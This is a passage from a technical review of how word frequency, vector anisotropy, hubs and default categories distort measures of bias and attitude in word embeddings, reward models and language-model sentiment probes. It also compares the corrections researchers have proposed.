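In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) put all the words of the English Wikipedia in random order. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so "nurse" appeared near "she" only by chance. A sound measure of bias should show no bias in the shuffled text.

One study trained two kinds of word vectors, GloVe and a version of Word2Vec, on five shuffled copies of Wikipedia. It scored each word by its average similarity to eight female words minus its average similarity to eight male words. Despite the shuffling, common words still came out as male, with large effects for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. With GloVe, rare words came out as female. Common words probably ended up closer to the male words because the male words are themselves more common than the female ones.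 "He" appears 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times.

The shuffled-text result casts doubt on some findings from ordinary text. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (*Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, 2022) found that 77% of the 1,000 most common words in GloVe were more associated with men than with women. The share fell to 65% for the top 10,000 words and 55% for the top 100,000. They took this as evidence that English treats men as the default. That may be true, but shuffled text produces the same kind of pattern, so the percentages can't show how much of the pattern comes from what people write about men and women.

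Frequency can distort an association, but it doesn't determine it. In the same study, among about 20,000 words that people had rated, those more associated with women tended to be more pleasant, even though female words are less common than male ones. This doesn't fit a simple link between frequency and pleasantness.

A companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), examined why this happens. When trained on shuffled text, vectors for common words were more alike than they should have been. This held for Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText, and for all 78 combinations of settings that the researchers tried. Early in Word2Vec's training, the vectors of rare words have probably hardly moved from their random starting points, while those of common words have had many updates. By the end of training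 on shuffled text, frequency accounts for more of the variation between vectors than anything else.

They also changed the frequency of a single word in ordinary text by deleting random sentences containing "he" until it appeared about a million times, then 100,000, then 10,000, leaving "she" almost as common as before. The remaining sentences with "he" were a random sample, so what people wrote about men had not changed. Yet when "he" was rare enough, GloVe made "war" and "battle" look more female than "hostess", and "lioness" tended to look male. They saw similar shifts when they compared "African" with "European" and "rich" with "poor".

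Neither study used lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, but the researchers expect the distortion wherever the two compared lists differ in frequency, and the shuffling experiment doesn't depend on the lists being about gender. Measuring the effect on a particular test of attitude requires running the experiment on that test's lists.

### Counting words directly

Valentini and colleagues compared the vector methods with a measure that needs no vectors. Pointwise mutual information is a measure of how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance. For a word *x* and a list of words *Y*, it is

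PMI(*x, Y*) = log [ *P*(*x, Y*) / (*P*(*x*) *P*(*Y*)) ]

where *P*(*x, Y*) is the probability that *x* appears within a few words of any word in *Y*. The bias of *x* towards list *A* rather than list *B* is the difference between two such values. The overall frequency of *x* cancels out, which leaves

PMI(*x, A*) − PMI(*x, B*) = log [ *P*(*x* | *A*) / *P*(*x* | *B*) ]

Suppose "nurse" makes up 4 of every 10,000 words near female words and 1 of every 10,000 near male words. Its bias is log 4, or about 1.39. If the text contains three times as many male words, the raw counts will have a ratio of 4 to 3, but the measure divides each count by its own total and still gives log 4. In shuffled text the two probabilities are equal, so the correct bias is zero. Researchers could measure attitude in a text by using pleasant words for *A* and unpleasant words for *B*.

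In both the original and the shuffled Wikipedia, this measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly towards male at every frequency. But its scores for rare words are noisy. If a name appears twice near a pleasant word and once near an unpleasant one, one more sentence can erase the difference. The measure also counts only direct co-occurrence. If people describe a place as "gorgeous" and the list contains only "beautiful", it doesn't count the compliment, whereas word vectors can detect it because the two adjectives appear in similar sentences. Longer lists reduce this problem. The measure describes a text, so it can't show what a model trained on that text represents.

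### The effect can reverse in transformers

Frequency also affects word vectors that change with context, but less consistently. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, tested 3,757 American first names in four transformers. They counted how often each name appeared in copies or approximations of the models' training text. In C4, a large collection of web pages, the median count was about 163,000 for white men's names, 17,000 for Black women's names and 13,000 for Hispanic women's names.

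In BERT, an early Google model, rarer non-white names tended to score as less pleasant, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. This often-cited figure comes from a single combination of model and word list. When the researchers replaced the lists of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words with lists of eight, the correlation in BERT was −0.02. In GPT-2 it was close to zero with either set of lists. Of the eight combinations they tried, the only other correlation above 0.2 was 0.23, in T5 with the short lists.

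Language models are also more likely to split a name into pieces if it is rare. BERT has a single starting vector for 62% of the white men's names but for only 8% of the Black women's names. Wolfe and Caliskan averaged the vectors of the pieces for each name that BERT splits, so part of a rare name's score may come from pieces that it shares with unrelated words.

They argued that the models overfit rare names, relying too heavily on the few sentences in which the names appeared. Their evidence was that the vectors of rare names varied less from sentence to sentence and changed more across the layers. However, Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a coding error in the comparison between layers. After he corrected it, frequency had no significant relationship with how much the vectors changed. The erratum doesn't affect the pleasantness scores, but it leaves the overfitting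 explanation with much less support.

Frequency also distorts cosine similarity in BERT, but in the opposite direction from Word2Vec. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, sometimes with different meanings. For example, "carry" means different things in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". They counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine was above 0.8, the cut-off that worked best on the training examples. For the most common words, human judges found the same meaning in 54% of the pairs, but only 25% of the pairs had a cosine above the cut-off.

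Common words appear in more varied sentences, so their vectors spread over a larger region. For almost 40,000 words, Zhou and colleagues measured the smallest sphere that would hold ten vectors of the same word. The sphere's radius correlated with log frequency at 0.62. The vectors for two uses of a common word can therefore be far apart even when both uses mean the same thing. The number of meanings a word has explains part of this spread, but frequency still mattered after the researchers accounted for it.

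BERT's similarity scores for common words are too low. If a test of attitude in BERT uses pleasant words that are more common than its unpleasant ones, this should lower the targets' similarity to the pleasant words and make the targets look worse. Word2Vec's scores for common words were too high, so a correction designed for one model could add to the error in the other.

Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting*, proposed a correction for BERT. They noticed that common words have longer average vectors and suspected that this lowers their cosines, since the formula divides by length. Their version multiplies each length by a factor α that gets smaller as the word gets more common:

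cos_α(*x, y*) = *x·y* / ( |*x*| α(*x*) |*y*| α(*y*) ), where α = 1 + *m*(*b* − log frequency)

They fitted *m* and *b* to human judgements, separately for function words such as "the" and for all other words. For a non-function word with a log frequency of 12, α is about 0.97. The correction would raise a cosine of 0.52 between two uses of that word to 0.55. That is just over their new cut-off of 0.545, so the pair would be classified as "same meaning" instead of "different meaning".

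The correction roughly halved the rate at which cosine fell with frequency. On new examples, it raised the share of same-meaning pairs found from 75% to 84%, but lowered the share of "same meaning" verdicts that were right from 64% to 61%. The researchers tested it on one model and one dataset, and didn't study its effect on bias tests. Under the formula, a target word's own α changes all its similarities by the same proportion, so it can make the word's association stronger or weaker but can't turn it from negative to positive. Only differences in α between the pleasant and the unpleasant words can do that.

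The length explanation is also incomplete. Doubling a vector's length doubles the product *x·y* too, so the cosine stays the same. Greater length lowers the cosine only if the product grows by a smaller factor than the length, and the researchers didn't explain why it would. Zhou and colleagues had earlier tried to predict human similarity ratings from cosine and frequency together. Adding frequency raised the share of variation explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%, which suggests that the distortion isn't simple.

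### Reward models and the mere-exposure effect

A reward model scores possible answers to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. The scores are supposed to represent what people prefer, so reward models are a natural place to look for evaluative attitudes. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten reward models that anyone can download. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 items for some models and 256,000 for others. They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

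Common English words tended to get higher scores. Positive words might be more common, so the researchers also controlled for each word's sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more common words.

| Prompt | Without controlling for sentiment | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

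Controlling for sentiment shrank the effect of word frequency a lot for "best" and less for "greatest". Much of the apparent preference for common words on those prompts therefore seems to have been a preference for positive words. Part of the drop could also come from a smaller sample, since only words on a sentiment list have a sentiment value. For "worst", the effect grew stronger. We would expect this if common words tend to be positive, because positive words are poor answers to that question, which would partly hide an advantage for common words.

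Christian and colleagues compared their result with the mere-exposure effect, the tendency of people to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc described in 1968. The comparison fits in that frequency raises a score meant to represent preference. But a preference for common words should raise their scores for "best" and lower their scores for "worst". Several models scored them higher for both, which suggests that the scores partly reflect how suitable a word seems as an answer, whatever the question.

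The researchers suspected that this comes from the language models that developers build reward models on, since those models have learned which words are common. A later study supports the idea that reward models inherit biases from the underlying language models, though it didn't test frequency. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words. The reward models differed even when they were trained on the same data with the same procedure.

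The leaning inherited from the language model reversed when the question did. On questions about the worst thing ever, the Llama models ranked the relationship words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked the achievement words higher. So an inherited leaning can behave like an attitude in a way that the advantage of common words mostly doesn't.

Familiarity seems to matter less for the style of whole answers. *One Bias After Another*, a 2026 study of persistent biases in reward models, tested whether reward models favour text that is typical of a particular language model. Typicality accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and for 4% to 16% for individual models. But the study measured how likely an answer was under one model relative to several others, which would cancel out any advantage of words that are common for all of them.

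Frequency also affects how language models compare two things. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (a 2026 study of models with fully public training data) asked models how popular various people and things were. Their answers followed the number of mentions in the training text more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia, especially when the models had to choose between two options. Mentions are a reasonable guide to popularity, but the result shows that models can use frequency to make a choice, and they may also do so when the question is about merit.

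### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to match the pleasant and unpleasant words on frequency. In the two-dimensional example, a researcher could use a pleasant word at (0.6, 0.8) and an unpleasant one at (0.6, −0.8). The association of a word at (*x, y*) is then 1.6*y*, so frequency has no effect. This works even if the targets differ in frequency, which is useful because matching the targets is often harder. Few Black women's names are as common as the typical white man's name, and researchers who studied only those few would learn little about the rest. However, researchers who change the pleasant and unpleasant words lose the protection of using lists that someone else drew up for another purpose.

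Regression keeps all the words and estimates the effects of frequency and group together. The names must vary in frequency within each group, or the two effects can't be separated. The regression must also use the right form for the effect of frequency. A straight line may be adequate for Word2Vec, but GloVe's vectors group words of similar frequency at both ends of the range, and a linear correction did almost nothing for BERT.

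Another approach is to remove frequency from the vectors. Wolfe and Caliskan describe a 2018 study by Mu and Viswanath in which the two main directions of variation in several sets of word vectors encoded frequency. Removing such directions made the vectors better at word similarity tasks. But if pleasant words really are more common, removing a direction that tracks frequency will also remove some of the valence the researcher wants to measure. Gong and colleagues instead trained vectors with a penalty that made common and rare words hard to tell apart, a method that requires retraining the model.

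A shuffled baseline is the best way to detect the problem, because any association in shuffled text must come from the method. It is less useful for correcting a score. Shuffling removes meaning, so frequency dominates the vectors more than in ordinary text, and subtracting the shuffled score would probably remove too much. The baseline is also impractical for a large language model, which would have to be trained from scratch on shuffled text and would learn little except word frequency.

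For most work on word vectors, it makes sense to start by counting how often the words on both lists occur in the training text, then match the pleasant and unpleasant words as closely as possible by frequency, and repeat the test on a shuffled copy of the text as a check. When a large language model's training text is secret, researchers have to estimate frequency from other collections, but they can count directly when it is public.

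### When frequency is part of the bias

All these remedies treat frequency as a nuisance, which is right if the question is how a text describes a group. Valentini and colleagues call the difference between the number of male and female words "a type of bias in itself", but say researchers can measure it by counting, without mixing it into a measure of stereotypes.

The distinction is harder to draw in the Twitter study. Black names are rare in some areas mainly because few Black people live there, which isn't evidence of how other residents feel about them. But people who dislike or avoid a group may also mention its members less. If so, controlling for name frequency removes some real prejudice along with the artefact. Controlling for the Black share of the population is less likely to do that, and with this control the test score was still significantly related to implicit and explicit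 bias. Van Loon and colleagues attribute this remaining relationship to name frequency distorting the vectors. Running the association test on shuffled tweets from each area would help show whether they are right.

Frequency may be one cause of harm in how a system treats people. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (October 2026) had current models choose between two names in various sentences, and estimated the effects of popularity, race, gender and age separately. The order of the names had the largest effect, with models between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to pick the first. Gender and age came next, followed by popularity and then race. The models generally favoured more popular and whiter names.

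Separating popularity from race helps to explain why a model makes these choices, but the effect of popularity can still do harm. If an employer used such a model to choose between applicants, a preference for popular names would disadvantage many non-white applicants, because their names are rarer on average. An auditor should therefore report both the total difference between groups and the difference that remains after controlling for frequency. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar concern about countries. How often a country appears in training text is closely related to its GDP, so a model that represents rarely mentioned countries badly will mostly disadvantage poor ones.

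## How nearness to the centre of the space favours default categories

A word's vector can end up near the centre of an embedding space because the word is frequent or because its meaning is general. "Person" fits many contexts, and so do words for the kinds of people whom writers treat as typical. Central vectors are fairly similar to almost all others, so a similarity test can make a default category look well liked when it is only central.

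### The average vector

If word vectors pointed evenly in all directions, their average would be close to zero. In practice it is large. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, split the vector of each word *w* into two parts:

*v(w)* = *μ* + *r(w)*

Here *μ* is the average of all the vectors and *r(w)* is the part of the vector specific to the word *w*. In five sets of English word vectors, *μ* was about a quarter to a half as long as a typical word's vector.

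Every vector contains *μ*, so any two vectors share this component whatever the words mean. When all the vectors have length 1, the average cosine over all pairs is the square of the length of *μ*. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, measured this length in models that turn whole sentences into vectors for search and classification. In the five models they examined most closely, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.85. Random pairs of sentences therefore have an average cosine of about 0.04 in one of these models and 0.72 in another.

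Cosines are higher still inside language models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) covers 21 open models, including Qwen3 and SmolLM3 from 2025. At the layers it focuses on, random pairs of vectors had average cosines between 0.86 and 0.99. Where the average is 0.99, two words with a cosine of 0.98 are less alike than the average random pair.

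The figure also depends on where in a model researchers take the vectors. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the average vector in GPT-2 grows from a length of 35 to 379 across the layers, while a typical word's distance from it shrinks from about 0.8 of the average vector's length to 0.3. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gives a more extreme case from Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. Ten sentences on unrelated subjects such as cats, pizza and quantum mechanics had an average cosine of 0.9999 in the model's final internal state, but only 0.453 when the researchers averaged its outputs over each sentence.

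A raw cosine therefore means little without the cosine between random pairs of vectors in the same layer for comparison. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures that baseline and the ratio of the average vector's length to the average length of the vectors. A ratio near 1 means that nearly all the vectors point the same way.

### A few numbers that dominate cosine

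Sometimes a few dimensions produce most of the similarity between two vectors. Suppose "holiday" is (30, 3) and "war" is (30, −3), where the second number is valence. Their cosine is (900 − 9) / 909 = 0.98, but it would be −1 without the first number.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for dimensions that dominate cosine similarity in four transformers. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, so they could work out how much each of the 768 dimensions contributed to the average similarity of random pairs of vectors. In the eleventh layer of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99%. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions together contributed 97%. The older Word2Vec and GloVe vectors had no dominant dimension.

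A dimension whose values are large but hardly vary does limited harm, because it pushes every cosine towards 1 and leaves their order much the same. If its values are large and vary a lot, it can determine which words count as similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted one dimension from the eleventh layer of BERT, the new similarity scores explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, compared with 99.8% for Word2Vec.

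The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. Setting them to zero in the last layer barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet, so cosine similarity in that layer is poor evidence about any attitude that guides what those models write.

### Hubs

Hubs are vectors that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. They can arise because random points in a space with many dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart. In 300 dimensions, if each coordinate comes from a standard normal distribution, two points are typically about √600, or 24.5, apart. A point at the exact centre is only about √300, or 17.3, from each of the other points, so it will be the nearest neighbour of almost all of them, even if it is unrelated to them.

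Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They counted an item as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. When they compared vocabulary entries with each other, the hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces and unused placeholders, and their prominence didn't follow word frequency.

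The researchers found a different kind of hub when they ranked words by how likely the model was to produce them next. These hubs were frequent items such as "the", "and" and commas, and they were often good guesses. On one collection of texts, the model Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% of the time when it wasn't. Nielsen and colleagues recommend correcting for the junk hubs but not the prediction hubs.

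An association test averages over many attribute words, which limits how much any one hub can distort the result. Hubs are more likely to mislead a researcher who lists the nearest neighbours of a group's name and treats the list as the model's view of the group.

### What the usual corrections repair

To correct this, Mu and Viswanath subtract *μ* from every vector, then remove the few directions along which the resulting vectors vary most, roughly one for every hundred dimensions. With GloVe, this raised agreement with human ratings of word similarity on six of seven test sets, including from 0.41 to 0.45 on SimLex, and lowered it from 0.77 to 0.74 on the seventh.

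Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections in transformers. Subtracting the average brought most models closer to human ratings, but it did little for the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary so much that they still determine which words are similar. Removing the top seven directions also generally helped, though not in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Standardising worked best. It subtracts each dimension's average and divides by its standard deviation, so no dimension can dominate through size alone.

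More recent measurements suggest that the average vector affects rankings less than one would expect from its size. Holmström and colleagues scored how much different languages mix among a word's nearest neighbours, and subtracting the average vector changed the scores by a mean of only 0.003. Ren and colleagues removed the direction of the average vector from 38 text-embedding models. Classification clearly improved in 29 of them and clearly worsened in none. But in the five models they examined closely, overall scores changed by less than one percentage point. The 38 models also over-represent those with large average vectors, which gain the most.

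Whitening, a stronger correction that evens out the variation in every direction, lowered the scores of all five models, by up to 5.2 points. Some of the unevenness evidently carries useful information.

Keeping only the largest directions is also a mistake. In Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, Holmström and colleagues found layers where two directions account for 98% of the variation. A probe restricted to those two directions identified the language of the text no better than chance, while a probe on the remaining directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. Valence could likewise be encoded in those smaller directions.

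### How a bipolar axis inherits the skew

Researchers often measure attitudes along a bipolar axis, a direction made by subtracting the average vector of one word set from that of another. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* compares these axes to semantic differential scales, on which people rate a thing between two opposites such as "good" and "bad". People who fill in such a scale take its midpoint as neutral, but the midpoint of an axis between two sets of vectors may not be neutral, because one set may be closer to the centre of the space than the other.

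In a hypothetical example, the first coordinate is centrality and the second is the property the axis should measure. Pole A is at (0.90, 0.44) and pole B is at (0.70, −0.71), so A − B = (0.20, 1.15). Dividing this vector by its length, 1.17, gives an axis of (0.17, 0.99). A neutral word at (1, 0) then has a reading of +0.17, towards A, even though it has a value of 0 on the property being measured. A less central neutral word at (0.3, 0), with the rest of its length in other dimensions, has a reading of +0.05.

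If A is a set of pleasant words and B a set of unpleasant ones, the central word appears to be better liked, by a margin of 0.12. If A and B are instead the names of two groups of people, neutral words will lean towards the group whose names are more central.

Subtracting the average vector doesn't fix this. Both poles contain *μ*, so it cancels out of A − B and the axis doesn't change. If *μ* is (0.6, 0), the two neutral words move to (0.4, 0) and (−0.3, 0), and their readings become +0.07 and −0.05. The zero point has shifted, but the gap between the readings is still 0.12.

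One remedy that does work is to match the two poles on centrality, as with frequency. Another is to remove the whole component of each vector that lies along the direction of *μ*:

*e′* = *e* − (*e·m*)*m*, where *m* is *μ* divided by its length

In the example, the axis becomes (0, 1) and both neutral words get a reading of zero. Ren and colleagues compared this projection with plain subtraction and found that average scores on ordinary tasks differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Such scores are a poor guide to how much the choice of method matters for a bipolar axis. Projection can also remove some valence, just as removing a frequency direction can.

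### Men as the default person

Philosophers and linguists have long argued that people treat men as the default human beings and women as a departure from that default. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested this with fastText word vectors from a 2017 web crawl of more than 630 billion words. They listed 30 words for people (such as "person", "someone" and "humanity"), 36 words for men and 38 words for women. The words for people had an average cosine similarity of 0.16 with the words for men and 0.14 with the words for women, an effect size of 0.47.

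They then replaced the words for people with words that describe people. Words for men were closer than words for women to a list of 538 personality traits (an effect size of 0.29), to a second list of 178 traits (0.19) and to 252 verbs for what people do or have done to them (0.26).

The researchers shuffled the gender words 10,000 times, so that "he" sometimes counted as a word for women. Shuffled lists almost never produced a difference as large as the real one. The main effect was 0.43 after they dropped "he", "man" and similar words that can refer to anyone, along with their female counterparts. They got similar results with GloVe vectors, with vectors from biomedical text, and with any single word left out.

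According to the *Supplementary online materials*, the words for men were not significantly more frequent than the words for women. That check compares only rank order, ignoring how many times more common one word is than another. Bailey and colleagues also argue that higher frequency would make the vectors of the words for men more precise, but not necessarily closer to those of the words for people. However, the shuffled-Wikipedia experiments show that frequency alone can make the vectors of common words more similar, so it may have contributed to the closeness between the words for men and the words for people.

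The trait results look more like a default than an attitude. The words for men were equally close to traits that raters considered typical of men and traits they considered typical of women, with an average cosine of 0.14 for both. The words for women were closer to the "female" traits (0.14) than to the "male" ones (0.13). This makes sense if writers use "man" for a person of any kind and "woman" mainly when gender matters. An association test on the same data gives an effect of 0.67 in the stereotypical direction, but it combines both comparisons into one number, so it doesn't show that nearly all of the effect comes from the words for women.

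Bailey and colleagues sorted the traits by gender stereotype, not valence, so their study doesn't directly test whether text is more favourable to men. Their list of 538 traits includes "abusive" and "gullible" as well as "brave" and "generous", so being closer to the list as a whole doesn't imply a favourable view. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues did measure valence in GloVe, and their results suggest that women have more pleasant associations than men, even though men appear to be more central to the concept of a person.

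### White names as the default

*Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), by Ohamadike and colleagues in *Social Science Computer Review*, examines the same problem for race. It starts from the premise that a bipolar axis treats its two poles as symmetrical, although one may be an unmarked norm and the other a marked exception. The researchers built axes from African and European names in three sets of word vectors, from Wikipedia and news text (Wiki-News), South African news and Google News. *Anchoring race*, a study of how best to build such axes, supports this choice of names. It found that sub-Saharan African and European names gave more stable axes than other categories and agreed best with human ratings.

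Ohamadike and colleagues then measured where neutral words and valence words fell, and found that both were closer to the white pole. The skew was strongest in Wiki-News, though the researchers had asked whether it would be stronger in the two sets with a more specific cultural setting, South African news and Google News.

If the model has a favourable attitude towards white names, pleasant words should lie closer to those names and unpleasant words farther away. If whiteness is a default category, words of every kind should lie closer to them, including neutral ones. The neutral words do lean towards the white names, which supports the researchers' interpretation that whiteness acts as the default. There could also be a favourable attitude, since the pleasant words could still lean further towards the white names than the unpleasant ones do. African names may also be rarer in these texts,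 which could produce part of the skew.

They also looked for overshoot, where subtracting one pole from the other exaggerates a word's association with one side, compared with its similarity to each pole separately. Overshoot favoured the Black pole in Google News and Wiki-News, and the white pole only in the South African vectors. The researchers attribute it to the spread of the names, because the more varied pole has more influence on the axis. So in two of the three sets, words were closer to the white names while the subtraction exaggerated their association with the Black ones. A word's position on the axis doesn't show this, so it helps to report its similarity to each pole as well.

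### Is being the norm a kind of favour?

A fair objection is that being treated as the normal case is itself an advantage. Bailey and colleagues argue that when decision-makers equate people with men, women's health, safety and working conditions suffer. They also cite a translation system that rendered "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure" into Spanish with a male doctor, despite the word "her". Such an error can occur even if nobody has expressed approval of men.

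But a category can have this kind of advantage whatever its valence. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), an early study of gender bias in word vectors, notes that "actor" is the default form and "actress" the marked one. It also points out that a flattering association can do harm. If text links women with "attractive", and this weakens their link with "professional", they may lose out. Using "favour" for both default status and positive valence would hide this kind of bias.

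Researchers can measure norm status and valence separately. Similarity to general words for people, as in Bailey's study, indicates norm status. To measure valence, they can use words that people have rated, and *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists one collection of 20,000 such words. According to the survey, ratings of valence, power and activity can also help uncover "benevolent" biases, such as describing women as pleasant but weak.

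An ordinary association test gives some information about how central a group is. Suppose one group's names have average cosines of 0.30 with pleasant words and 0.28 with unpleasant words, and another group's have 0.20 and 0.10. The first group is closer to both lists, with an overall average of 0.29 against 0.15, which suggests that it is more central. The second group has the more favourable association, because the gap between its pleasant and unpleasant averages is 0.10 against 0.02 for the first, provided that the two word lists are equally central. A researcher who looked only at similarity to pleasant words would conclude that the first group was better liked.

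## Probes for sentiment and emotion, and whose attitude they read

In "Maria hates the opera that everyone praises", Maria and the public have opposite attitudes to the same opera. A fixed vector for "opera" can't represent either attitude. A probe on a transformer's activations might recover both, but it might also respond to something simpler. At least four things in this example could affect a probe for sentiment:

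- Word valence: "hates" is unpleasant, "praises" is pleasant and "opera" is close to neutral.
- Maria's attitude to the opera, which is negative.
- The public's attitude to the opera, which is positive.
- The model's own evaluation of the opera, which the sentence doesn't reveal. It would have to show in what the model chooses in its current role.

Sentiment analysis researchers have long faced a version of this problem. The survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) distinguishes the sentiment of the speaker, the listener and the people or things a text mentions, and notes that most research has looked only at the speaker. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020) uses the term "opinion holder" for the person who holds a view. In the example, Maria and the public are both opinion holders, and the speaker's view of the opera is unknown.

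### Finding a sentiment direction

The best-known study of sentiment inside language models is by Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They used small open models, GPT-2 small and the Pythia family, and short film reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it." They recorded the residual stream at the adjective for 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, then looked for a sentiment direction in five ways:

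- Mean difference subtracts the average activation for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones.
- K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using the labels, and takes the line between the centres of the clusters.
- Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most, also without using the labels.
- Logistic regression is a linear probe that predicts whether an adjective is positive.
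- Distributed alignment search adjusts a direction until swapping its value between a positive and a negative review has the largest effect on the model's output.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other and close to zero with a random direction. The agreement is impressive because two of the methods did not use labels for which adjectives were positive. But all five methods used the same adjectives, so any accidental difference between the positive and negative adjectives, such as word frequency, would affect all five directions.

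The researchers then measured words from ordinary web text along each direction and had GPT-4 classify those with the most extreme readings. Its labels matched the direction for 78% to 89% of these words, depending on the method. Words in the middle of the range were mostly neutral. The direction therefore places good and bad things on opposite sides of neutral, which a measure of prominence would not do.

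Negation is a harder test, because words and message can differ in sentiment. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" are negative but the message is positive. In GPT-2 small, both words read as negative in the first layers and as positive several layers later. Across 27 such examples, 78% to 100% of the readings flipped between the first and tenth layers, depending on the method. A probe on an early layer therefore mostly measures the valence of individual words, while the same kind of probe on a later layer can also reflect the surrounding words.

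### Patching along one direction

To find out whether the models use this direction, Tigges and colleagues swapped its value between two texts. This is directional patching. They ran the model on a positive review and on a matching negative one, then replaced the sentiment reading in one run with the reading from the other:

*h′* = *h* − (*h·d*)*d* + (*h*₂*·d*)*d*

Here *h* is the activation in the current run, *h*₂ is the activation at the same place in the other run, and *d* is the sentiment direction, with length 1. Suppose *h* is (5, 3) at "great", *h*₂ is (2, −4) at "terrible", and *d* is (0, 1). Patching changes *h* to (5, −4), so the sentiment becomes that of "terrible" and everything else stays the same. Steering can push an activation beyond its normal range, but patching uses a sentiment value that the model produced on a similar text.

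The table shows how often patching a single layer of Pythia-1.4b reversed the sentiment of the model's output. The real reviews come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. For each method, the figures are for the layer that worked best.

| Direction | Template reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 54% |
| Mean difference | 82% | 17% |
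| Logistic regression | 86% | 17% |
| K-means | 73% | 15% |
| Principal component analysis | 73% | 12% |
| Random | 0% | 1% |

All five directions affect the output far more than a random one. On real reviews, the direction chosen for its effect on the output worked about three times as well as the others. The logistic regression direction classified words in web text best, but it reversed only 17% of the outputs for real reviews. A direction can therefore classify sentiment well without being the main one the model uses. Tigges and colleagues warn that distributed alignment search may overfit and push activations outside their normal range.

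### Sentiment at commas and names

To work out the sentiment of a sentence, a model attends to words like "hated", but it also gathers the sentiment at words and punctuation marks that have none of their own. In film reviews, GPT-2 small copied sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the later word "movie", and used it from there.

Tigges and colleagues also tested models on stories about two people who are invited to a gala. In one, John hates parties, Mary loves them, and the text ends with "John feels very". The model should continue with "nervous" rather than "excited". Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model that could do the task, copied information about John's attitude from the comma after "John hates parties" to the second "John" and to "feels".

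The researchers then replaced activations in the opening phrases ("John hates parties,") with those from a version that swapped the two people's attitudes. They measured the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous" before it converts them to probabilities. Replacing the phrases and their commas reduced the difference by 75%. Replacing only the words reduced it by 38%, and only the commas by 37%. When they put 22 irrelevant tokens (words or pieces of words) after each person's preference, the full stops became slightly more important than the phrases.

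They also tested commas in real reviews, using only reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so this removed 76% of the model's accuracy above chance. Removing the direction only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point.

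A probe at "opera" in Maria's sentence may therefore miss her attitude, which the model could have stored at a later mention of her name. The stories show that a model can track two people's attitudes separately, since it has to identify John as the one who hates parties. But the researchers swapped whole activations in the stories, not just the sentiment direction. They tested the direction itself at commas only in film reviews, where the opinion is usually the reviewer's. So it is still unclear whether the single sentiment direction would distinguish Maria's attitude from the public's.

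### Sentiment beyond one direction

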